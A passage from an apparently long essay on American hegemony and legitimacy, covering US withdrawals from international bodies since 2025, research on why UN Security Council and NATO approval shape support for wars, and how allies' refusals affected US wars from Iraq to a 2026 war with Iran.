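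This weakens the book's evidence, and the book doesn't fully address the problem. It shows that the United States broke rules with few consequences, but other governments had decades of reasons to believe that it would not attack them. Their tolerance may have depended on that belief. If so, the mild response to each breach was a benefit of earlier restraint, and a state that had a worse record or had lost other governments' trust might face much stronger reactions. Nobody can tell from events between 2001 and 2007 how much of this trust was left.

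Other contributors thought American power was less useful or less durable than the book implied. Simon Bromley argued that the largest economies could each block joint efforts to manage the world economy, however strong the American military was. Christopher Layne thought American dominance was already ending because of debt, distant wars and the rise of China. He cited forecasts that China's economy would pass America's as early as 2020. It has by measures that adjust for China's lower prices, but at market exchange rates it was still well behind in 2025.

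Brooks and Wohlforth had already partly answered Layne in their book, where they claimed only that the United States would have about twenty years to reshape the system. This limit makes Legro's question harder to avoid, because most of those years have passed and the United States has spent the most recent ones leaving institutions.

### Leaving and punishing since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered it out of 66 more international bodies and treaties, including the 1992 convention that underlies the climate negotiations. He also went further against the criminal court than Bush had. After the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the administration sanctioned eight of its judges and three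 of its prosecutors by the end of 2025. These sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid American companies to deal with them, which can make it hard to use a bank card or an online account even in Europe.

Some of the results support Brooks and Wohlforth. In June 2025, after Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied a global minimum tax, the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the minimum tax. More than 140 countries and territories accepted an exemption the following January. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization was due to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the organization's members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

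In both cases the United States was escaping or blocking a rule, and threats are well suited to that. It has been less successful at making other countries' institutions do what it wants. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted an agreement on pandemics without the United States, by 124 votes to none. After the first sanctions on the criminal court, 79 countries, well over half of the court's members, declared their support for it. In October 2025 the court's judges convicted a militia leader of crimes in Darfur, in the case the United States had allowed to go ahead twenty years earlier.

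None of this shows that the wider order is turning against the United States, and governments that resent the sanctions have mostly avoided retaliating. But leaving makes poor use of the advantages that Brooks and Wohlforth describe. Grewe found that earlier dominant states got much of their influence from deciding what the law would be about, and the United States can't do that in meetings it no longer attends.

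## What does approval by the UN Security Council change?

President Trump has withdrawn the United States from other international bodies but not from the UN Security Council, where it can block any decision it dislikes. The Council authorises force by passing a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. At least nine of the fifteen members must vote for the resolution, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it.

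A dominant state doesn't need the Council's approval to win a war. The UN has no army to lend it, and in 1991 the foreign troops who came to help free Kuwait were a military burden on the Americans. Yet Alexander Thompson notes in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), an article about international organisations, that the United States had obtained the backing of the Council, NATO or both for virtually every intervention since 1990. The main exception was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scholars disagree about what the United States gained from this backing.

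### Telling other states when to resist

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, observes that since about the time of the Gulf War, governments have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would hurt them. He finds this hard to explain if legitimacy comes from law or morality. The Council's members vote as governments rather than as judges, for whatever reasons they like, and one veto can block a war that most people think is just.

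Voeten argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about what a war will lead to, not for an independent ruling on whether it is right. In this view, the great powers have in effect agreed that the Council marks the limit of what the dominant state may do with its army, so everyone takes a war without the Council's approval as a sign that the dominant state has gone too far.

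Other states need such a signal because resisting a dominant state alone is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments will each lose 4 if the dominant state gets its way. They can stop it only if both resist, and they each lose 1 if they do. A government that resists alone loses 5. Each will therefore resist only if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above one in four. Both may give in, although they would do better to resist together. If they both know that states treat a war without the Council's approval as unacceptable, each can expect the other to resist. The dominant state gains as well, because it can use force with the Council's approval without uniting others against it.

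This protection weakens as the dominant state gets stronger. If the harm from resisting is 3, each government has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will resist. If the harm is more than 4, neither will resist, however clear the signal is.

### Showing that its aims are limited

Thompson thinks Security Council approval gives others information they could not get from the dominant state's own promises. He borrows from research on committees in the US Congress, which found that legislators learn more from a committee with varied members than from a committee of enthusiasts. A "coalition of the willing" consists of governments that already agree with the dominant state, so others learn little from its support. The Council's members come from different regions and have different interests, so their approval is harder to win.

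In his account, foreign governments mostly understand what a war will do but can't be sure what the dominant state wants. Going through the Council limits that state's options, forces it to bargain, delays it and lets its critics watch what it does. A state that only wants to drive an invader out of a small country loses little by accepting these constraints, while one that plans to take over the region would have to give up much of what it was fighting for. Other governments can therefore treat a state's willingness to go to the Council as evidence that it won't target them next.

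Most people have little reason to study other countries' wars, so foreign publics use the Council's vote as a shortcut for judging them. In a January 2003 poll, two thirds of Canadians said that if the UN and the Bush administration disagreed about Iraq's weapons, they would believe the UN. A government that wants to help the dominant state will face less opposition at home if the Council has approved the war.

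How much a vote reveals about whether a war is justified depends on how selective the voters are. Suppose people think a proposed war is as likely to be justified as not. A selective council approves half of all justified wars and 10 per cent of unjustified ones, while a permissive alliance approves 90 per cent of justified wars and 60 per cent of unjustified ones. Approval should raise people's confidence that the war is justified to 83 per cent if it comes from the council, but only to 60 per cent if it comes from the alliance. Refusal should lower their confidence to 36 per cent if it comes from the council and to 20 per cent if it comes from the alliance, because the alliance rarely rejects a justified war.

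Thompson doesn't think dominant states go to the Council because they believe they should. An American official said of the first Bush administration's efforts in 1990 that they "did not flow from lofty principles of international unity." The official may have wanted to sound tough, as Hurd warns officials often do, but the remark fits Thompson's view that the United States was trying to limit the political damage of going to war. His book *Channels of Power* (2009) applies the same argument to American policy towards Iraq from 1990 to the aftermath of the 2003 invasion.

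### Respect for the law

A simpler explanation is that people prefer lawful wars. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and NATO's approval can't replace the Council's. Some people may respect the law for its own sake, and others may worry that a country which breaks it will damage its reputation or encourage others to break it too.

States that want to intervene routinely seek unanimous Security Council votes and make major concessions to get them. This makes little sense if they only want to act lawfully, because then nine votes without a veto should be worth as much as fifteen, and a vetoed resolution should be worth no more than none. It makes more sense if they want to show foreign governments and publics how widely others agree.

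### What approval does for a president

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, studied the rise in a president's approval rating that often comes with an international crisis. They looked at every dispute from 1945 to 2001 in which the United States and another state threatened or used force, and used regression to estimate the effect of the Council's support while holding other factors constant. They found that this support raised the president's rating by as many as 9 points.

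That is a large effect, but presidents decide when to ask the Council, and its members are more likely to agree when a war is easy to defend, so Americans might have supported such a war anyway. By Thompson's count, the Council also passed only seven Chapter VII resolutions during the Cold War, compared with more than two hundred between 1990 and 2004, so the result must depend heavily on a small number of crises.

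Polls about the interventions themselves suggest that the Council matters less. *Social Cues* (Chu, 2025) compares American polls from seven cases of actual or proposed humanitarian intervention, meaning the use of force to protect another country's people. Support averaged 31 per cent for Rwanda and Syria, where neither the Council nor NATO had approved intervention when the polls were taken. It was 53 per cent for Kosovo, where only NATO approved, and averaged 55 per cent for the four cases that the Council endorsed. The averages are weak evidence, because support in those four cases ranged from 74 per cent for Somalia to 34 per cent for Haiti, where something other than the Council clearly mattered.

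### Separating the Council from NATO

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by telling randomly chosen groups of people different things about the same war. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues did this in a national telephone survey about a hypothetical American intervention (*Let's Get a Second Opinion*, 2011). According to Chu, endorsement by both NATO and the Council raised support by about 24 to 27 percentage points. But people heard either that both had endorsed the war or that neither had, so we can't separate the effect of the Council's endorsement from that of NATO's.

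Jonathan Chu, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, separated the effects of NATO and Council support. Between 2015 and 2017 he showed Americans an invented news article about armed groups that had killed thousands of civilians in a foreign country, chosen at random from five that included Chad and Yemen. The American government wanted to intervene in every version, but the versions differed in whether NATO and the Council supported intervention. He then repeated the experiment abroad, asking people whether they approved of an American intervention. The table gives the change in support in percentage points.

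| Respondents | Number | NATO's approval | The Council's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, first survey | 1,000 | +26.4 with the Council opposed | +4.3 once NATO had approved (possibly chance) |
| Americans, second survey | 408 | +15.7 on average | +6 on average |
| Japanese, two surveys combined | 7,852 | +16 with the Council opposed | +7 with NATO opposed |
| Egyptians | 1,839 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

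In Japan, as in the United States, the Council's approval added little public support once NATO had approved, but NATO's approval still raised support when the Council had already approved. Japan is not a member of NATO, so its public was not simply siding with its own alliance. In Egypt, support for an American intervention rose by almost 6 points when the Arab League approved of it.

Chu also had YouGov survey 103 members of the British House of Commons in 2023. Forced to choose, 47 per cent said they would be more likely to support an intervention approved by NATO but not the Council, and 21 per cent preferred one approved by the Council but not NATO. The survey was not an experiment, and it does not show why members answered as they did. They also had to imagine the Council approving a war that NATO rejects, which has never happened. It is unlikely to happen because Britain, France and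 the United States all belong to NATO and can veto a Council resolution.

The Council's approval still raised support in both countries when NATO opposed the war. An experiment just after the 2016 American election, described on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, suggested that Trump could win more support for his policies by working through the Council, particularly among Republicans. Even so, the Council seems less special than its legal position would suggest.

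### Law, information or belonging?

The legal explanation fits these experiments least well. In Chu's first survey, only 237 of the 1,000 Americans knew that the Council was the only organisation he listed that could lawfully authorise force, and NATO's approval raised support among those 237 too. In another survey, he told some people that the intervention would be illegal without the Council's authorisation. This reduced support when NATO opposed the war, but made almost no difference when NATO approved it.

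Chu also discusses a 2015 experiment that supports the same conclusion. Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda told each Japanese respondent that the United States had won a unanimous Security Council vote for war, won a divided vote, lost to Russian and Chinese vetoes, or never asked the Council because it expected to lose. Approval of the war was about equal in the first three cases and lower when the United States had not asked. A vetoed war is just as illegal as one that was never put to a vote, so legality does not explain the difference. Tago and Ikeda thought respondents were giving the United States credit for seeking approval. But the British and French governments would have supported the United States in all three votes, and their support may have been enough to raise approval.

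Chu prefers the second reading and builds a theory on it. He argues that people approve of what their group approves of, partly because they want to follow its norms, join in what it does and keep its good opinion. For Americans and Japanese, the relevant group is the world's democracies. NATO can speak for that group, but the Council can't, because it also includes governments such as China's. The theory is constructivist, though it concerns voters more than states.

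Some of his evidence fits this well. NATO's approval raised support by about 30 points among Americans who associated it with "friends" or "democracy", twice as much as among those who didn't. Associating NATO with "military" made no clear difference. The effect of NATO's approval was almost unchanged, at about 26 points, when people were told how many lives an intervention would save, what it would cost and that no ground troops would go. So Americans' support did not rise simply because they expected allies to share the cost.

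Chu's survey in Japan gives little support to Thompson's argument about neutrality. Chu asked respondents about the countries in each organisation and used their answers to estimate how independent they thought each organisation was. On one measure, 40 per cent saw the Council as very independent, but only 1 per cent saw NATO that way. People who rated the Council as more independent were not clearly more influenced by its approval. The Council's approval also did little to reassure respondents who thought the United States used force unwisely, raising their support by 2 or 3 points, while NATO's raised it by 14.

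But a different information theory could explain these results without assuming that people need to belong. Thompson mentions the well-established finding from communication theory that people learn more from others who want similar things. An American who trusts the British and Canadian governments to judge a war roughly as she would has a good reason to change her mind when they approve of it. An Egyptian may have the same reason to listen to the Arab League. NATO's refusal would also be especially bad news, as in the example of the easygoing alliance. Chu's large effects include the effect of refusal, because they compare a war that NATO approved with one that it opposed.

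Another of Chu's findings is ambiguous for a similar reason. Support for the war changed by 15.5 points depending on whether the United States, Canada and several European countries were for or against it. The change was 32.8 points when people also heard that NATO took the same position as these countries. Chu concludes that an institution makes the group's opinion count for more. But NATO acts only when all its members agree, so people who hear of its approval also learn that more governments are in favour.

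Chu measured beliefs that might explain why NATO's approval mattered to people. The largest identifiable part of the effect, 6.7 of 26.4 points, went through the belief that the war would be good for America's reputation. People may care about reputation because they want to belong to a group or because they worry that other countries will stop cooperating. For now, the evidence favours the view that approval matters because of people's ties to particular countries, rather than because they value lawfulness or neutrality. It doesn't settle whether those ties make people feel obliged or just make some governments more believable.

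These survey results hardly affect Voeten's explanation, because respondents don't have to decide whether to resist the United States. His theory predicts that governments will treat a war without the Council's approval as unacceptable. Most did not treat the Kosovo war that way, which suggests at least that governments can make exceptions when they like a war's purpose.

### From opinion to policy

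Even a good experiment on public opinion can't show that approval changes what a dominant state does. Participants read one short article about an invented crisis and answer at once, without hearing politicians argue about it for weeks. Chu studied only wars to protect civilians, so the Council's approval might matter more for wars with less attractive aims. He also didn't survey people in any country that the United States might attack.

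Policymakers may also care more about approval than voters do. In survey experiments, American foreign policy elites respond to it more strongly than the public does, and those who have made foreign policy decisions value it especially highly. Approval can therefore affect policy even when voters aren't paying attention. But leaders can also ignore or get around public opinion. Sarah Maxey, a political scientist writing in 2025 about the legacy of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, argues that the problem for American democracy is less what the public thinks than how elites misuse or bypass its consent.

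Syria is the best evidence that a lack of approval can stop a war. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed more than a thousand people with nerve gas, and President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, wanted to bomb its forces. Russia would have vetoed any resolution authorizing the strikes. On 29 August the British Parliament voted against joining him, and opposition to the strikes grew in France. Obama then asked Congress for its approval, though he believed he could act without it. Before Congress had decided, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Obama called off the attack.

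Chu treats this as evidence for the importance of friendly democracies, and the timing of the British vote supports him. But most Americans already opposed intervention, and the agreement with Russia gave Obama another way to deal with the weapons. In April 2017, after another nerve gas attack, President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without the approval of the Council, NATO or Congress. About half of Americans supported the strike in polls over the following days, and Republicans were far more enthusiastic about it than they had been about Obama's plan.

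## What has it cost the United States to fight without approval?

In 2017, American ships fired missiles at Syria in a strike that lasted minutes. The United States needed nothing from other governments, so it lost little by acting without their approval. Longer wars require airfields near the enemy, permission to fly over the countries in between, and often other countries' soldiers and money. We can count most of these, so we can compare wars that had the Security Council's approval with wars that didn't.

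### Kuwait in 1991 and Iraq in 2003

The United States fought Iraq twice in twelve years, and the UN Security Council authorised only the first war, by 12 votes to 2 in November 1990. The cost figures below for the first war come from the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress. Those for the second come from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which both work for Congress.

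| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops in the campaign | About 200,000 | About 47,000, nearly all British |
| Cost to the United States before contributions | $61 billion | $815 billion by 2014 |
| Money from other governments | $54 billion towards the war | $14.9 billion in pledges for rebuilding, mostly loans |
| Turkey | Let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its bases | Refused a ground invasion from its territory, allowed overflights |

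The lack of a resolution doesn't explain most of the difference between the totals, because the fighting in 1991 lasted six weeks and the later figure covers an occupation of more than eight years. The share that other countries paid is a fairer comparison. In 1991 they paid $54 billion of the $61 billion, or about 89 per cent. In the later war the United States was paying some of its partners to take part. The Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that the United States had spent about $1.5 billion on transporting and supporting troops from 20 other countries.

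Approval can't explain all of the 89 per cent. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid about $33 billion of the total, and they would presumably have paid without the Council's vote, since the war freed Kuwait from Iraq and protected Saudi Arabia. Iraq did not threaten Japan or Germany, which together paid nearly $17 billion, but both relied on American protection. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted 370 to 53 to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless it paid the full cost of keeping them there. The Council's vote probably made it easier for the Japanese and German governments to defend the payments at home, but it was not the only pressure on them.

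Getting approval also cost the United States money, including nearly $7 billion of Egypt's debts that it cancelled. It also cut most of its aid to Yemen, which had voted against the resolution. A hegemon without legitimacy may have to buy or force support, but in 1991 the United States did some of both to get legitimacy.

The mandate may also have affected how the war ended. The resolution authorised force to free Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush stopped once Kuwait was free, though little stood between his army and Baghdad. In their memoir *A World Transformed* (1998), he and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that occupying Iraq would have exceeded the UN's mandate and broken up the coalition. They also gave reasons unrelated to approval, such as the difficulty of ruling the country and of leaving it. By 1998 many Americans thought they should have removed Saddam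 Hussein from power, so the two men had reason to justify their decision. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a president had the means to go further and named his partners' likely reaction as a reason not to.

The clearest loss in 2003 was the northern front. American planners wanted to send the 4th Infantry Division into Iraq through Turkey, and offered the Turks about $6 billion in grants and much larger loans. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained, leaving the motion three votes short of the required majority. Ships carrying the division's equipment waited off the Turkish coast for weeks, then sailed to Kuwait. The division reached Iraq in April, after Baghdad had fallen.

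Turkey's constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops only in cases that are legitimate under international law, and the Turkish president, Ahmet Necdet Sezer, had insisted on a further Security Council resolution. So the United States probably lost some votes in parliament because members believed the war was not legitimate. Turks also had selfish reasons to refuse. They remembered the trade they lost after 1991 and feared the war would create a Kurdish state on their border. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks anyway. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, argued two years later that an attack from the north would have caught more of Saddam's men and left a smaller insurgency, but he had an obvious motive for blaming Turkey.

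India is a rare case where we can check whether a government that cited the lack of a mandate meant it. In July 2003 it turned down an American request for about 17,000 soldiers, but said it could consider sending them under an explicit UN mandate. In October the Security Council authorised a multinational force under American command, and India still sent no soldiers. It may have wanted a different kind of mandate, but by then insurgents had bombed the UN headquarters in Baghdad, and any government had good reason to stay away. According to the Government Accountability Office, the number of non-American foreign troops in Iraq fell from about 24,000 in December 2003 to 12,600 in May 2007, although the authorisation remained in force. Approval after the invasion did not bring the help that the United States might have had with approval beforehand.

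### Flying around the objectors

Some governments that opposed the invasion of Iraq still helped it in small ways. PBS's *Spain closes airspace to U.S. planes involved in Iran war* reports that France and Germany let American and British fighters cross their airspace in 2003. The French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, had made a famous speech against the war at the UN, but he told his own parliament that allies had to respect certain practices, including overflight rights.

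Allies had been less accommodating before. In October 1973, when the United States flew weapons to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria, most of NATO's European members kept the transport planes out of their bases and airspace because they depended on Arab oil and feared losing it. The planes refuelled at Lajes, a base in the Portuguese Azores, flew on through the Strait of Gibraltar, and delivered about 22,000 tons. In 1986 France and Italy closed their airspace to American aircraft on their way to bomb Libya, and the bombers from Britain had to fly around over the Atlantic, which added more than 2,000 miles to the round trip. A state with enough refuelling aircraft can fly around closed airspace, and both operations went ahead.

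### Who refused what in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), the two governments said they wanted to change the regime and target Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab states, many of which house American forces. The United States claimed self-defence. On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted a resolution, proposed by Iran's Arab neighbours, demanding that Iran stop attacking them, but the resolution did not authorise the American attack.

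Spain refused the most. Its government would not let American forces at the Rota naval base and the Morón air base take part in the war. American forces have used both bases since 1953, and both are convenient stops on the way to the Middle East. Macias (2026), in *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition*, reports that the United States moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft out of Spain over the first weekend of the war. On 3 March President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain. The next day his press secretary said that Spain had got the message and agreed to cooperate, but the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, denied it. On 30 March Robles said that the ban also covered Spanish airspace.

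The threat doesn't seem to have changed the Spanish government's position. One reason may be that the European Union sets trade policy for all its members, which makes it hard to punish one of them alone. Spain's refusal also depended a lot on who was in office. A conservative Spanish government co-sponsored the resolution on Iraq in 2003, and in 2026 the main conservative party supported the war on Iran. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, a socialist, called the war illegal.

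Italy and France set narrower limits, though reports of them differ slightly. Muller (2026), in *Spain responds to reported US plans to punish NATO allies*, says that neither country let American aircraft use its bases or airspace to attack Iran. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports in *خلال 48 ساعة .. حليفان للناتو يُربكان شبكة العمليات الأمريكية في أوروبا* that at the end of March, Italy stopped several American bombers from landing at Sigonella, a base in Sicily, because Italian law requires parliament's consent before anyone uses the country's territory for an offensive operation. It also reports that France barred planes carrying military supplies to Israel. But The Aviationist (2026), a website about military aircraft, describes an American bomber heading south over France in mid-March, so the French ban was probably partial.

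Britain stayed out of the first American strikes on Iran, then gave the United States limited use of its bases. In his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Keir Starmer told the House of Commons on 2 March that he had stayed out because it was his duty to judge the national interest. After Iran attacked Gulf states where many Britons live, he let the United States use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. He called this collective self-defence and published a summary of the legal advice. The Irish Times' *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment* (2026) reports that the permission did not let American planes fly from England to kill Iranian leaders. Trump complained that Starmer had taken too long. On 20 March Britain extended the permission to missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships.

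It is hard to say how much this limit restrained the United States. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether a distinction between defensive and offensive missions could hold in a theatre of war. Even if bombers from Britain hit only permitted targets, they would free aircraft based elsewhere to hit the others. The restriction made Britain less responsible for the offensive war but did not necessarily make that war smaller.

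The refusals lengthened some bomber missions, according to The Aviationist. The United States had reportedly considered basing bombers at Morón, so they could fly down the middle of the Mediterranean. It put them at Fairford, in the west of England, which added many hours to each mission. Other bombers flew from Missouri through the Strait of Gibraltar, where international law gives aircraft a right of passage that Spain can't withdraw, and Spanish air traffic controllers kept them clear of other planes. Portugal left Lajes open, as it had in 1973. The longer flights used more fuel and tired the crews, but the war was in its fifth week and showed no sign of slowing down.

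### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran responded to the bombing by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A country can bomb from a distance, but to keep a sea lane open it must escort ships for months within range of enemy missiles, with minesweepers and air cover from nearby bases. The American navy had retired its four Gulf-based minesweepers in 2025, but European navies still have some.

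Trump condemned his NATO allies for not sending their navies and questioned why the United States belonged to the alliance. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said Europeans had offered what they could, which was to clear mines and escort ships once the fighting stopped. Six months into the war, the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) still described the British mission as one that would start after the conflict. Disapproval may have contributed to the allies' reluctance, but so did danger. Even in the lawful war of 1991, Germany and Japan sent minesweepers to the Gulf only after the shooting had ended.

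Reuters reported in April that an internal Pentagon email listed ways to punish unhelpful allies. Muller describes two of them, suspending Spain from NATO and reviewing American support for Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina also claims. But the NATO treaty has no provision for suspending a member. The email reportedly did not propose leaving the alliance or closing American bases in Europe, which would have hurt the United States as well. In August, Altman and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*, reported that the United States was investing in room for more bombers at the base that Spain had closed to this war. American planners apparently expect Spain to allow use of the base under a future government or in a future war.

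Only Saudi Arabia's refusal seems to have stopped an American operation. On 3 May, during a ceasefire, Trump announced Project Freedom, a plan to guide stranded ships out of the strait under American protection. It began the next day, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates. Trump paused it on 5 May, after two ships had got through.

He said that Pakistan, which was mediating between the two sides, had asked for time to finish an agreement. Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom* (2026) relays a different explanation from NBC, which reported that the plan had surprised the Saudis, that they barred American aircraft from Prince Sultan Airbase and their airspace, and that their crown prince did not change his mind when Trump called him. The New Arab's *Did Saudi Arabia force Trump to suspend 'Project Freedom'* (2026) interprets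 the same report as a warning that Saudi Arabia could deny this access. The White House said that it had told its allies in advance. Both explanations could be true, since losing air cover would give a president a strong reason to negotiate.

The Saudis don't seem to have objected that Project Freedom was wrongful. Fakti's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reopen their bases and skies to US military*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, says that the Gulf states doubted the United States would protect them, because American officials had played down Iran's latest strikes. The Journal also reported, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, that the White House threatened to withhold missile interceptors. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait soon lifted their restrictions. For two days, they had more influence over American conduct than Spain had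 in a month of calling the war illegal, because of their location and the harm they would suffer if Iran retaliated.

The war has gone badly for the United States since then. The two sides signed a memorandum in June, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) says it soon broke down over the strait. The United States is blockading Iran's ports and escorting ships itself. In the first days of December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, and that oil prices were more than 30 per cent above their prewar level. The American military said it had turned back 163 vessels.

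Trump did change course in one respect by stopping short of a new bombing campaign. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters analysis published in Khaleej Times in November, says he had become convinced that more bombing would not change the outcome and might lead Iran to attack Gulf oil and gas facilities. Gulf governments had warned him of this, and Iran had already hit them with more than 7,000 missiles and drones. His party had also just done badly in the midterm elections, and the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. These reasons concern military risk, oil and votes, and nothing in the reporting suggests he held back because other governments thought the war wrong.

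### Venezuela and Greenland

Trump has contrasted Iran with Venezuela, where he says the United States won a war in one day. Early on 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized President Maduro and flew him to New York for trial. Neither the Security Council nor Congress had authorised the operation, and the United States did not return Maduro. The fighting was over before anyone could refuse to help, and the United States used its own ships and bases, including those in Puerto Rico.

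Some partners had already withdrawn help from the campaign that led up to the raid. In November 2025 news organisations reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. But on 7 January, four days after the raid on Caracas, Britain openly helped the United States seize a Russian-flagged tanker in the North Atlantic and said this operation was lawful. Britain was judging each operation separately, as France and Germany may have done after the invasion of Iraq.

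Trump had talked of running Venezuela, but he left Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge and called off a second wave of attacks, saying her cooperation had made it unnecessary. Congress may have had some influence. On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further military action there. The resolution failed the following week, 51 to 50, after two Republicans changed sides, saying the administration had assured them that no American troops were in the country.

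Trump gave way most clearly over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally. He wanted the United States to own the island. On 17 January 2026 he announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that would last until they agreed to a sale. Several of them had just sent soldiers to Greenland. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that he would not use force. Later that day he dropped the tariffs, citing a "framework" for a deal that he had discussed with NATO's secretary general.

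Legitimacy is one possible explanation for the outcome of the Greenland case, since nearly every European government had said that only Greenlanders and Danes could decide the island's future, but there are several others. American share prices had fallen by about 2 per cent the day before, and Trump complained about it in his speech. The European Union was preparing tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. Several Republicans in Congress had objected, and polls found that very few Americans favoured taking the island by force. The United States also had little to gain, because a 1951 treaty with Denmark already lets it keep bases there.

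These explanations partly involve legitimacy. Investors were worried about a trade war between allies, and the Europeans were willing to start one because they thought the demand outrageous. They had accepted high American tariffs the year before without retaliating. So a shared belief about borders probably helped to create the cost that Trump avoided. But he may have avoided it as he would any other expensive quarrel, and his conduct doesn't show whether he ever came to see the demand as wrong.

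### How the three schools fare

Much of this fits the realist view. Starmer said explicitly that he was acting in the national interest, the Gulf states wanted protection from Iranian missiles, and the Europeans who stayed out of the strait avoided a dangerous job. The war on Iran went ahead anyway. Realists can call the refusal of bases soft balancing, and until May its main effect was to change flight times. The obstacle the United States couldn't get round was Iran's ability to mine a strait and hit its neighbours, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

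Realism explains the form of the refusals less well. If Britain only wanted to stay out of trouble, it gained little by allowing strikes on launchers but not on leaders, since Iran had reason to resent either kind of strike. Iran had launched a drone at a British base in Cyprus before Starmer announced any permission. The distinction he drew fits the legal idea of self-defence much better than it fits the risk to Britain. He may have drawn it to satisfy his party and voters, but then he was limited by what they believed. Spain's refusal is harder still for realists to explain, because Spain accepted a threat to all its trade with the United States when it could have helped with the war quietly. They can reply that Sánchez doubted the threat and expected to gain votes, but this comes close to explaining every possible decision by some hidden interest.

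Liberal institutionalists have the best explanation of the financial cost. Other countries paid 89 per cent of the cost of the 1991 war and have not come close to that share in any American war since. The help that the United States lacked in the Strait of Hormuz is also the kind that a broad coalition is good at providing. Their theory fits the case of Spain too, which the United States couldn't expel from NATO because the rules gave it no way to do so. But the comparison with 1991 makes their theory look stronger than it is. The first Bush administration got the Security Council's approval because it was reversing an invasion. Russia and China would not have voted to overthrow Iran's government, however patient the diplomacy, so the United States could only fight without approval, choose a smaller aim or not fight. Ikenberry expected a leading state to see the advantage of the smaller aim,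 but the United States did not choose it in 2026, despite the consequences it had faced after 2003.

Constructivists can explain why governments that depended on the same American protection refused different things, and why several of them distinguished between attacking Iran and defending its neighbours. They can also explain de Villepin's speech about overflights, in which a norm among allies helped a war that France thought wrong. There is less support for their larger claim that repeated breaches weaken a dominant state's whole position. If the quarrel over Greenland had done general damage, the eight countries that Trump threatened with tariffs should have been less helpful five weeks later than those he left alone. But Spain and Italy, which he had not threatened, both refused. Britain and Germany had been threatened, and Starmer said that Germany, like France, was prepared to help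 the United States stop Iran's missile attacks. This test is crude because it covers few countries and the threat alarmed the whole European Union, but governments seem to have decided mostly on what they thought of this war.

The general cost might still exist, since Spain, Italy and France all did something in 2026 that France and Germany had thought improper in 2003. Or these governments may have returned to how allies behaved in 1973 and 1986. We'll know more when the United States next asks to use Morón.

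## How have dominant states treated peoples whose consent they did not need?

In 2026 Spain made an American war less convenient by closing two bases. The peoples Spain conquered in the sixteenth century seldom had anything comparable to withhold. Neither did most Native nations in the United States by the mid-nineteenth century, or the Africans whom European traders shipped across the Atlantic. Their disapproval did little harm to the strong. If legitimacy restrained the strong at all, it was mostly because other people objected or because the strong had doubts of their own.

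### A warning nobody could understand

In 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, asked the Spanish settlers of Hispaniola by what right they made war on people who had done them no harm. King Ferdinand's advisers took up the question, and one result was the Requerimiento, or Requirement, which the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted in 1513. Commanders had to have it read aloud before they attacked.

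The reader of the Requerimiento told his listeners that God had put St Peter in charge of all humankind, and that a later pope had given their lands to the Spanish crown. They had to accept the Church and the crown as their superiors. If they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them, and "the deaths and losses which shall accrue from this are your fault" (translation in University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *El Requerimiento (1513)*). The reader then asked a notary to certify in writing that he had said all this.

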